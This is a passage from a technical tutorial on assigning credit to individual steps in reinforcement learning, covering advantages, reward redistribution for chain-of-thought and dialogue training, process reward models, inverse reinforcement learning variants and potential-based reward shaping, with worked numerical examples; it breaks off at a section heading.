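With Q-values, the agent chooses L then x and earns 3 instead of 4. The Q-value of L already includes the 2 that the reference policy would earn at B, and the agent collects that 2 again when it picks x. R gets no such bonus, because the reference policy would miss the reward available at C.

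Advantages avoid the double counting. When chance plays no part in the transitions, each advantage equals

step reward + value of the next state − value of the current state

Summing along a trajectory cancels the values of the intermediate states and leaves the true return minus the starting state's value, which is 3 here. Every total is therefore exactly 3 below the true return, so the ranking is correct. If the transitions are random, the same holds on average.

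Jia, Rakhlin and Xie use a similar two-step case in their proof, where the best policy earns 1 and the policy trained on Q-values earns only 2/3. But if the reference policy picked each action at B and C with probability 1/2, the Q-value totals would be in the right order, with 4 for L then x and 6 for R then x.

The theorem holds for any reference policy, but a poor one may help little. If it never solves the problem from any unfinished text, every step before the last has an advantage of zero and the last step gets all the credit. Advantages also don't reveal the true step rewards. In the example, L and R have advantages of 0 and −3, although their true rewards are 1 and 0.

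### Redistributing the reward over a chain of thought

In a chain of thought, no reward arrives before the answer, so a segment's advantage is the change it makes to the probability of success. RUDDER uses the same difference. Measuring it by sampling continuations is slow. *RREDCoT* reports that this took 100 hours of GPU time for 30 problems, with at most 40 segments per chain.

Their own method avoids writing any continuations. It requires a reference solution as well as the right answer, and works as follows:

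1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A program splits the chain at line breaks and similar markers. It then merges neighbouring pieces, starting with those where the model was least uncertain about its next words, until a manageable number of segments remains.
3. After each segment, the model calculates the probability it would give to the reference answer and to the reference solution if they came next.
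4. The segment's credit is the total change in these two probabilities. The program converts the credits into shares and uses them to weight the training update for each segment.

For example, leaving aside the reference solution, if the probability of the right answer is 0.1 at the start and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 after each of three segments, the first segment gets no credit and the other two get half each. GRPO would give all three the same credit.

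The shortcut introduces bias, because a chain heading for a correct but very different solution may not make the reference solution any more likely. The method's inventors assume such cases are rare, which is more plausible for standard mathematics problems than for open-ended ones.

They trained Qwen3-4B Instruct, a model with four billion parameters, for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with up to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five tests:

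| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.2 | 42.9 | 26.7 | 90.6 | 78.1 |
| GRPO | 85.0 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 91.5 | 80.4 |
| RREDCoT | 90.8 | 58.3 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 82.3 |

RREDCoT did better on four tests and slightly worse on the fifth. The gains are modest, and training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation as GRPO. AIME is a competition with 30 questions a year, so even the largest difference amounts to fewer than two questions. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell how much of the gains is due to chance.

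RUDDER's guarantee also requires the shares calculated from the credits to add up to 1. In this experiment, the researchers divided each credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values, so the shares add up to 1 only if no segment lowered the forecast. For example, raw credits of 0.6 and −0.2 become shares of 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. In a smaller experiment, they used a formula that makes every share positive. Those shares add up to 1, but a segment that made the right answer less likely still gets positive credit when the answer turns out right.

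### Redistributing the reward over a conversation

Conversations rarely come with a reference solution. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead ask the agent after each turn what plan it would settle on if the conversation ended there, and check whether that plan would work.

The scenarios are everyday arrangements between two people with private information. In one, Maya asks Leo for help with a client pitch. If Maya can attend, she only wants her slides reviewed, and if she can't, Leo has to present. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both, so Leo can't always succeed by making the same offer.

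Training runs the conversation in both versions. After each of the agent's turns, it gives the conversation a number called a potential:

- The potential starts at 0 and rises to 0.25 if the agent's tentative plan would work in its own version.
- Once both conversations have revealed the fact that differs, it rises by another 0.10 if the plan works and the plan from the other version wouldn't. It falls by 0.10 in the opposite case.
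- After the final turn, it returns to 0.

Each turn's reward is the change in potential, plus the final score on the last turn. Suppose a successful conversation has three turns, with potentials of 0.25, 0.35 and 0 after each turn in order. The original rewards of 0, 0 and 1 become 0.25, 0.10 and 0.65. The total is still 1 because the potentials cancel, as the state values did in the sum of advantages. If the conversation had failed with a score of 0, the last turn would have received −0.35, cancelling the earlier credit.

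The final score depends mainly on whether the two participants separately record the same workable plan, which a program checks. A language model judges whether the conversation supports that plan. Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 384 conversations and tested it on 240 tasks, counting a task as a success only if it passed both checks:

| Training method | Successful tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
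| PPO, with the whole score on the last turn | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 26.3% |
| PPO with redistributed rewards | 28.3% |

The method succeeded on eight more of the 240 tasks than PPO and five more than GRPO. Kang and colleagues used one training seed for these comparisons, so the differences could easily be due to chance. When they moved the same credits to randomly chosen turns, the success rate was 26.3%. This suggests that the timing of the credit matters, but the difference is again only five tasks. On a separate negotiation task, the redistributed rewards led to agreement in 64.0% of dialogues, compared with 60.5% for PPO and 53.5% for GRPO.

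### Learning step rewards from an expert's solutions

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to train a process reward model from a stronger model's solutions. It needs no step labels or access to the stronger model itself. The training solutions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with four for each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 coding problems.

Training then repeats a cycle:

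1. The model in training, called the learner, writes several solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program checks the final answers. It adds the learner's correct solutions to the expert's and keeps the failed ones as a contrast.
3. The reward model changes its token scores to raise the average for the first group and lower it for the second. Failed solutions count for more if they have a high reward or if the learner was unlikely to write them.
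4. The learner trains on a combination of the final result and the new step rewards. The step rewards have a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1, against 1 for the final result.

A standard form of IRL requires a sum over every possible text, which no computer could calculate, so the third step uses weights instead. Wu and colleagues found the process unstable until they added the learner's own correct solutions to the expert group. The working method therefore relies on final answers as well as expert behaviour.

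The main comparison is with RLOO, the same training algorithm using only the final result. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests and two coding tests:

| Method | Maths, 3B model | Coding, 3B model | Maths, 4B model | Coding, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the expert | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Step scores from continuations | 30.7 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 36.4 |
| RLOO, final result only | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
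| rePIRL | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

rePIRL has the best average in every column. The 3B model's gain in mathematics is fragile, however. About three-quarters of it comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy rose from 3.3% to 10.0%, or from one solved problem to three. The untrained model had also solved three. The gains in coding are larger relative to the other methods.

Wu and colleagues also froze the reward model and used it to train a fresh copy of the 4B model with no feedback on final answers. The result was comparable to training with that feedback, so the reward model was more useful than its small contribution to the main experiment suggested. But it is trained only to separate successful solutions from failed ones, so a high score may mean that a step is sound or just that it resembles Claude's writing style.

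### Credit for steps that only predict success

A scorer trained on finished solutions can reward a phrase because it is common in solutions to easy problems, just as the earlier regression rewarded the lamp. Continuations provide better evidence of a step's effect because they compare the same text with and without the step, but they only measure its effect on one particular model's chance of success.

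The weakest-link method described earlier is meant to find the step responsible for a wrong answer. Jia, Fang and colleagues first trained a model to give each partial solution a probability of containing an error, and used the highest of these as the prediction for the whole solution. The model quickly stopped producing useful scores for anything but the complete solution, which contains every step and was therefore enough to predict the outcome.

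To fix this, they replaced the maximum with a weighted average. The weight of each partial solution is proportional to exp(p/α), where p is its error probability and α is a setting. Steps that seem more likely to be wrong still count the most, but every step has some influence on the prediction. A very small α makes the average close to the maximum, while a very large one gives every step nearly equal weight. They prove that the correct labels are the unique best fit if α is small enough and the data meets certain conditions. One condition is that a solution's answer is right if and only if every step is correct.

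### Right answers from wrong steps

Real solutions often break that condition. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports separate judgements of each step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a right answer, 350 of 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong, and in solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. Spreading the final result evenly across the steps rewards those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones.

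In a physics example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model had to compare the magnetic forces in two pairs of magnets shown in a picture. It chose the right option but described the first pair as attracting, when the picture showed two south poles facing each other. An answer check would reward that reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that this is an error by the checker if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only a correct answer.

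Overrating a step can do disproportionate damage in training. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) considers the common practice of rewarding a model while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. At the optimum, each step's probability is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.3 multiplies its probability relative to the alternatives by about 20.

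### When the model changes

A step's chance of success depends on the model that finishes the solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) splits the error of a step score into two parts:

score − success rate of the new model = (score − success rate of the old model) + (success rate of the old model − success rate of the new model)

More training data can reduce the first part but not the second. If a step led to success 80% of the time with the old model and 30% with the new one, a score that is exactly right for the old model would be 0.5 too high for the new one.

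Whether stale scores matter depends on how they are used. The theorem of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie implies that the old model's exact advantages would still lead to the best policy. Its raw success rates might not, and they would also be misleading as predictions of the new model's performance. RREDCoT and the conversation method avoid stale scores by recalculating them with the current model, and rePIRL keeps updating its reward model.

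### Agreement with human labels

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often step labels based on sampled continuations match human labels. They sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. Agreement with the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across the seven models used to write the continuations.

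Larger models didn't do better, partly because capable models often recover from mistakes. If a model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight continuations will succeed and the step will be labelled correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that steps labelled correct based on very few successes behave like mislabelled ones in training.

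Xie and colleagues had a language model read the successful continuations and discount any that explicitly corrected the step being scored. With the better of two judges, agreement rose to between 66.9% and 71.0%. They also retrained the process reward model several times, replacing labels that differed strongly from its predictions with those predictions.

The table shows how this affected results on two tests. The ProcessBench score is high only if a model both finds the first error in flawed solutions and accepts sound ones. The last column gives Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on four problem sets when each method chose one of the model's eight answers to each problem.

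| Method | ProcessBench score | Accuracy, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| The same, discounting self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| The same, with repeated retraining | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 76.1% |
| Majority vote | – | 75.8% |
| A single answer, with no selection | – | 72.7% |

Trained on the uncorrected labels, the reward model found the first error in only 12.6% of the flawed solutions to Olympiad-level problems. Using it to choose among eight answers gave worse results than taking a single answer. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an existing model trained on filtered labels, was much better at finding errors. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also reports that keeping only the labels on which different methods agree can improve reliability.

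Even so, the best reward model in the table beat a majority vote by only 0.3 percentage points. A large improvement in finding errors barely improved the choice of answers, so accuracy on final answers is a poor test of whether the step scores are right.

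## Inferring rewards from behaviour that carries no score

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers rewards from an agent's choices when the record contains actions but no scores. Many different rewards usually fit the same choices, so a method needs a model of the agent's behaviour and a rule for picking one reward or reporting several. The main variants of IRL differ in their model and rule.

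### Assuming that the demonstrator is always right

The oldest variant assumes that the demonstrator (the agent whose behaviour is on record) always acts optimally. This assumption alone can't identify a useful reward, because any behaviour would be optimal if every step were worth zero. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the first solution to Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000. Their margin method picks a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour outscores every alternative by as much as possible. A later version by Ratliff and colleagues requires a larger margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstrator's.

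Suppose the demonstrator in the running example always goes R and then x, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. Assigning a reward of 1 to R and to x at C, and −1 to every other step, gives R then x a total 2 higher than the next-best path, which is the largest margin possible. But raising L's reward to 1 leaves that margin unchanged, so the rule doesn't determine whether L or R is better.

Mistakes cause a more serious problem. If an agent is always optimal, every action it takes must be tied for best. A record that includes all four trajectories would therefore imply that all four have the same return, even if one of them appears only once. People make mistakes, and they also care about things the observer hasn't measured, so most later methods allow for some randomness.

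### Reading rewards from noisy choices

The usual model of noisy choice gives better actions a higher probability, but never certainty:

probability of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(Q) over all the actions in s)

Here Q is the step reward plus the value of the next state, and the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Economists call this choice rule the logit model, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax. One can also divide the Q-values by a noise setting before taking the exponential, which is 1 in the example.

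At B, the true rewards are 2 for x and 0 for y, so the agent picks x with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. At C, where the rewards are 4 and 0, it picks x 98% of the time. The values of B and C are ln(e² + 1) = 2.13 and ln(e⁴ + 1) = 4.02. The Q-value of L is therefore 1 + 2.13 = 3.13, and that of R is 0 + 4.02 = 4.02, so the agent chooses R 71% of the time.

An observer who knows only the percentages can run this calculation backwards. If an agent picks one of two actions with probability p, the difference between their Q-values is ln(p/(1 − p)):

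| Choice | Probability | Difference in Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| x over y at B | 88.1% | 2.00 |
| x over y at C | 98.2% | 4.00 |
| R over L at A | 70.9% | 0.89 |

The first two differences are also differences in step rewards, because the episode ends after x or y. The last one includes the values of B and C, so finding the rewards for L and R takes an extra assumption. If the observer knows that y is worth 0 in both states, B must have a value of 2.13 and C a value of 4.02. C is then worth 1.89 more than B, but R's Q-value is only 0.89 higher than L's, so the observer correctly concludes that L's reward is 1 higher than R's. If the observer had assumed that y was worth 1 at C, L's reward would have seemed 2 higher than R's, and the predicted behaviour would have been exactly the same.

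The noise setting is an assumption too. An agent with half the noise and half the rewards would make the same choices.

Close decisions are also easier to measure than lopsided ones. In 100 visits to C, the agent would pick y about twice. The estimated difference would be 3.5 if it picked y three times, 4.6 if it picked y once, and infinite if it never picked y.

### Matching feature counts

Larger problems need a systematic method for finding rewards that explain the choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most popular method, introduced by Ziebart and colleagues. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a route's distance and number of turns. A policy that produces the same expected feature totals as the demonstrator therefore earns the same expected return, whatever the true weights are.

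Many policies can match the totals, so the method picks the most random of them, which assumes the least beyond what the record supports. It measures randomness by causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Ordinary entropy also counts chance in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with unpredictable and possibly risky outcomes. The most random matching policy has the softmax form above, and the weights that enforce the match are the reward weights.

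The rule for finding these weights is easiest to derive when actions fully determine the next state. The probability of a trajectory is then exp(its return) divided by the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories, and its logarithm is

return − ln(sum of exp(return) over all trajectories)

Raising a feature's weight slightly increases the first term in proportion to the feature's total in the recorded trajectory. It increases the second term in proportion to the total that the current model expects. Averaged over the record, this gives

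gradient = observed feature count − expected feature count

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Work backwards from the end of the episode to calculate the Q-values, and from them the probability of each action.
2. Work forwards from the start to calculate how often each feature should occur.
3. Raise the weights of features that occur more often in the record than in the model, and lower the others.

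In the running example, the features can simply be the six state-action pairs. The table starts with all rewards at zero and uses the frequencies from an unlimited record:

| Step | Observed count per episode | Expected count at the start | First gradient | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L at A | 0.29 | 0.50 | −0.21 | 0 |
| R at A | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0 |
| x at B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 |
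| y at B | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.22 | −1 |
| x at C | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 2 |
| y at C | 0.01 | 0.25 | −0.24 | −2 |

The final rewards reproduce the agent's behaviour exactly, and each trajectory's total is 2 below its true return. So if the noise model is right, behaviour alone gives as much information here as the four scores do, apart from a constant. It also leaves the same gap as regression and RUDDER, giving L and R equal rewards.

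The approach works on real records. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart and colleagues used it to predict nearly 80% of the routes in a held-out sample of taxi journeys in Pittsburgh. The largest published application they know of is by Barnes and colleagues, who fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

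### The same model in economics

Economists had solved much of this problem before machine-learning researchers took it up. In their version, called dynamic discrete choice, an agent always picks the best action, but its reward includes a random component that only the agent can see. If these private components are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the agent's choices follow the softmax formula. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the economists' model and the softmax model are the same when the noise has the same scale and the private components average zero, so they can't be distinguished from a record of states and actions.

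They still explain the same choice differently. When the agent picks y at B, Gleave and Toyer interpret this as a random mistake, while an economist would say that the agent had a private reason to prefer y on that occasion. Using the results to correct the agent's decisions would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

Rust's 1987 algorithm already solved the agent's decision problem for each candidate reward, compared the predictions with the record and adjusted the reward. In 1993, Hotz and Miller avoided solving the whole problem again for every candidate by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and inverting them, as in the example above. However, errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the rewards.

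Economists have also thought harder about which extra assumptions are believable. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised-fiction readers in which Lee and colleagues fixed the reward for quitting at zero. This assumption is easier to defend than a zero reward for an arbitrary action, because a reader who quits neither pays for the next episode nor reads it.

This work often aims to predict behaviour under conditions nobody has observed. Denmark, for example, has long had very high taxes on new cars, and they have varied too little to show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then used those preferences to simulate alternative taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

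### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior and updates it according to how well each reward predicts the behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks that x at C is equally likely to be worth 4 more than y or the same as y, and then sees the agent pick x on both of two visits. The probability of those two choices is 0.96 if x is worth 4 more and 0.25 if x and y are worth the same, so the probability that x is worth more rises from 50% to 79%.

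The original version, by Ramachandran and Amir, also uses softmax choices, but its Q-values assume the agent acts perfectly from the next step onwards. In the running example, that makes L worth 3 and R worth 4, so the predicted probability of R is 73% instead of 71%. Rawat and Rust point out that this treats randomness in the agent's current choice as error but ignores the errors it will make later. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the margin method gives the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

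A distribution over rewards shows where the record is uninformative. In the example, if the agent always goes R, the observer remains as uncertain about x and y at B as before. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that knowing this uncertainty matters most in settings like medicine, where an algorithm should be cautious about basing actions on rewards it can barely estimate.

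The drawback is that the standard approach samples thousands of candidate rewards and has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem for each, which can take hours with a neural network. Chan and van der Schaar instead train two networks together. One gives the mean and variance of the reward in each state, and the other gives Q-values that predict the demonstrator's actions. A penalty keeps the two consistent by discouraging Q-values that imply rewards unlikely under the first network's distribution.

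Their method needs only recorded trajectories, and they applied it to medical data. But they acknowledge that using a single set of Q-values is theoretically suspect, because one set can't represent every reward in the distribution. The method's uncertainty estimates are therefore approximate.

### Letting a classifier supply the reward

Adversarial methods avoid calculating expected counts by taking the reward from the kind of classifier described earlier, which learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. In the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), an ideal classifier outputs

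expert's frequency / (expert's frequency + learner's frequency)

for each state-action pair. If the expert takes a step three times as often as the learner, the output is 0.75. Once the learner matches the expert, it is 0.5 everywhere, and the reward no longer distinguishes any step from any other. GAIL can therefore produce a good imitator while leaving almost no information about what the expert wanted.

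Adversarial IRL (AIRL) tries to fix this by splitting the classifier's internal score into two parts:

g(s, a) + γ h(next state) − h(s)

The h terms are meant to absorb the value of being in a better position, which leaves g as the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a four-legged robot that lost the use of two legs after training. GAIL's policy failed completely, but with AIRL's reward the robot learned a new way to crawl. The proof that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, requires deterministic transitions and a reward that depends only on the state. Many rewards also depend on the action, as in the running example.

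### Smaller updates in trust-region IRL

Adversarial training is often unstable, while the older method of matching counts has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem after every change to the reward. Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way between the two. Each round of their method, TRIRL, has three stages:

1. A classifier compares the learner's steps with the expert's, and the reward moves provisionally in the direction this suggests, by a step of size ε.
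2. The policy improves on the provisional reward, but it may move only a limited distance from the previous policy.
3. The method calculates a number η that measures how strongly this limit held the policy back, and shrinks the reward's step to ε/(1 + η).

For example, if ε is 0.5 and η is 4, the reward moves by only 0.1. Diwan and colleagues prove that the policy from the second stage is exactly optimal for this corrected reward, given the method's noisy-choice model. So TRIRL finds a reward that suits the policy it already has, instead of searching for the best policy for a new reward.

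With 30 demonstrations per task in most cases, TRIRL's aggregate score was 2.4 times that of earlier imitation methods. The more relevant test here is whether the reward works by itself. Diwan and colleagues froze the learned reward and trained a new agent on it from scratch, first in the original environment and then in one with altered physics or layout. The expert scores about 1:

| Task | Method | Original training | New agent, same environment | New agent, altered environment |
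|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | TRIRL | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| | AIRL | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Ant | TRIRL | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| | AIRL | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Half-Cheetah (headwind) | TRIRL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| | AIRL | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Hopper | TRIRL | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| | AIRL | 0.68 | 0.12 | – |

AIRL imitated the expert better on Hopper, but its reward was of little use to a new agent, so successful imitation doesn't show that a method has found the reward. TRIRL's rewards are clearly more reusable, but they don't always work well. On Half-Cheetah under Martian gravity, the new agent scored only 0.30.

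The best results came from a version that puts a separate limit on how much the policy can change in each state. This departs slightly from the theory, so the guarantee applies less directly to those results. The version that follows the theory closely did poorly on a humanoid robot.

### Returning every compatible reward

Feasible-set methods report all the rewards that fit the record. With one optimal demonstrator, these are the rewards under which no other policy does better. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, extend the idea to several imperfect ones. For each demonstrator, the user states how far short of optimal its behaviour might be, which gives the constraint

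best possible return − demonstrator's return ≤ stated shortfall

In the running example, suppose a demonstrator always goes L and then x, with a stated shortfall of 1. This rules out every reward under which some other trajectory is more than 1 better. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of remaining rewards never grows. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can narrow to rewards under which the unseen optimal policy is best, even if every demonstrator is far from optimal, as long as their mistakes differ enough.

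Their main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so none was close to optimal, but together they covered all 20. The table shows how far short the truly optimal policy fell when judged by the recovered reward, so lower is better:

| Number of demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
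| 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy barely improved because it rewards what demonstrators do often, and at any given portal 19 of the 20 made the same mistake. The same thing happened with five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. A language model trained on their combined records with maximum entropy ranked the correct answer above a slightly flawed one only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. With feasible sets, it did so 70% of the time on average.

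The constraints alone always allow a useless solution in which every step has the same reward. Kim and colleagues therefore pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor policy. Their method also depends on the stated shortfalls being correct. A shortfall that is too small can exclude the true reward, while one that is too large excludes very little. When nobody knows how good the demonstrators were, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with large shortfalls and gradually reducing them, a heuristic that has no guarantee.

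### Inferring preferences from a single state

Sometimes the only record of behaviour is its result. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) describes a robot that enters a room with an intact vase in the middle. If the owner had wanted the vase broken, or hadn't cared, it would probably have been broken by now, so the robot can infer that the owner wants it intact. A basket of apples near a tree suggests that someone wanted to pick apples, since someone must have put them there.

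Reward Learning by Simulating the Past looks for the reward that makes the observed state most likely, taking into account every past that could have led to it. Suppose we know only that an episode in the running example ended with action x. Under the true rewards, R then x would account for 73% of such cases and L then x for 27%. The algorithm averages the feature counts of the two possible pasts, weighted by these percentages, and uses the result in the gradient in place of the observed counts. The percentages change as the estimated reward changes.

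Listing every possible past is feasible only in small environments. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead trains neural networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. The method then simulates forwards from where the backward run ended, using the current reward estimate, and compares the feature counts of the two runs. If the estimate wrongly rewards breaking the vase, the forward runs break it and the backward runs don't, so the method raises the reward for an intact vase.

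They tested this on simulated robots, using one state from a policy trained on the true reward. A simpler baseline just rewarded the robot for staying close to the observed state's features:

| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Staying close to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah, running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
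| Cheetah, running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |

The baseline won both running tasks, so the state itself, which includes the speed of every joint, provided much of the information there. Simulating the past was more useful for balancing on one leg, a less obvious skill, where it produced similar behaviour and the baseline did not. The exact scores mean little because each task had three runs and the results varied widely between them.

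A single state can also be misleading about what someone values. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would stay intact whether or not its owner cared about it. Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room may belong to someone who likes it clean but is too busy to tidy up.

### Relabelling old experience

An agent that is learning several tasks produces many failed attempts, and some of them would have been good attempts at a different task. Hindsight relabelling reuses them under the task they fit best. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, show that the best way to choose the new label is a form of IRL:

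probability of a task given a trajectory ∝ prior probability of the task × exp(return under the task) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories for that task, and it corrects for tasks on which every trajectory scores high. Suppose the agent in the running example has a second, easy task in which every trajectory scores 5. R followed by x scores 4 on the original task, so picking the higher score would assign it to the easy one. However, R followed by x is the best possible result on the original task and only average on the easy one. If the two tasks are equally likely beforehand, dividing by Z gives the original task a probability of 74%. For L followed by y, which scores 1 on the original task, the probability is 12%.

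A common earlier technique treats the state the agent ended up in as the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this is a special case of their rule. On six goal-reaching tasks, their method learned at least as fast as the earlier techniques, and on two versions with very rare rewards it was the only method to make progress. Relabelling with random tasks also worked surprisingly well, so some of the benefit comes from reusing data.

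This kind of IRL requires the user to supply the reward function for every task in advance, so it doesn't discover an unknown reward. The new label also doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. Even random movement gets the label of some task, which is harmless for training but would be a poor explanation of the agent's past behaviour.

### Choosing a variant

The choice of method depends first on whether new behaviour can be simulated. AIRL and TRIRL need to run the learner in the environment many times, so they can't be used on records of patients or shoppers unless a good simulator exists. For such records, Rawat and Rust describe newer estimators that work directly from observed transitions. One of them, GLADIUS, uses neural networks but still requires an action with a known reward in every state.

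The choice of method also depends on how good the demonstrators are. Maximum causal entropy tolerates occasional random mistakes, but it can do very badly when most demonstrators make the same mistake, as in the portal experiment. Margin methods make sense only when there is strong reason to believe the demonstrator was optimal, for example because it was a program that calculated the best action.

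| What the record holds | Variant to try first | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A competent demonstrator, few states and known transitions | Maximum causal entropy | Features that cover what the demonstrator cares about |
| Few demonstrations, where errors would be costly | Bayesian IRL | A prior, and heavy computation or an approximation |
| Demonstrations by a robot, with a simulator | TRIRL, with AIRL as a comparison | Many simulated episodes |
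| Logged human decisions, with no simulator | Dynamic discrete choice | An action whose reward is known |
| Several demonstrators with different weaknesses | Feasible sets | A limit on how far each falls short |
| Only the state that someone left behind | Simulating the past | A model of how actions change the environment |
| An agent's old attempts at a known set of tasks | Hindsight relabelling | A reward function for every task |

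## Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

Ridge regression, RUDDER and maximum causal entropy IRL all gave L and R equal rewards in the running example, although L earned 1 and R earned nothing. More records of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because many sets of step rewards produce the same data. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, and partially identifiable if unlimited data would only narrow it to a known set of alternatives. Step rewards are usually only partially identifiable.

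### Shifting reward from one step to the next

Adding a number k to L's reward and subtracting k from the rewards for both x and y at B leaves every trajectory's total reward unchanged, because a trajectory that starts with L includes exactly one action at B. L followed by x still scores (1 + k) + (2 − k) = 3, and L followed by y still scores (1 + k) + (0 − k) = 1. We can likewise add a different number to R's reward and subtract it from the rewards for x and y at C.

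No other change preserves all four scores. Each branch has three rewards but only two scores, so choosing the first step's reward determines the other two. Two rewards can therefore be chosen freely, one on each branch.

These shifts are a case of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the rewards as follows:

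shaped reward = reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the example. The potential is zero at the end of the episode. The potential of each state along the way is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. Only the subtraction of the starting state's potential remains, so every return from that state falls by that amount.

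The two free numbers in the example are Φ(B) and Φ(C). Φ(A) must be zero for the totals to match the scores. Potential shaping can turn the true rewards into any set of rewards in the table below. For example, RUDDER adds 1 to the true reward for L and subtracts 1 from those for x and y at B, which gives 2 for L, 1 for x and −1 for y.

| Rewards | Φ(A) | Φ(B) | Φ(C) | L's reward minus R's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
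| True rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole score on the last step | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, vanishing penalty | 0 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0 |
| RUDDER, coin-tossing agent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy IRL | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Advantages, for the earlier reference policy | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

RUDDER's potentials are the average rewards that a coin-tossing agent would still earn from B and C. The advantages use their reference policy's state values as potentials. Ridge regression's potentials result from its penalty on large rewards. The scores give no reason to prefer any of these choices over the others.

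*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that, in finite episodes, every end state needs a potential of zero to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Suppose y at C led to a separate end state with a potential of 5. R followed by y would then score 5 and overtake R followed by x, which scores 4.

### What scores and noisy choices determine

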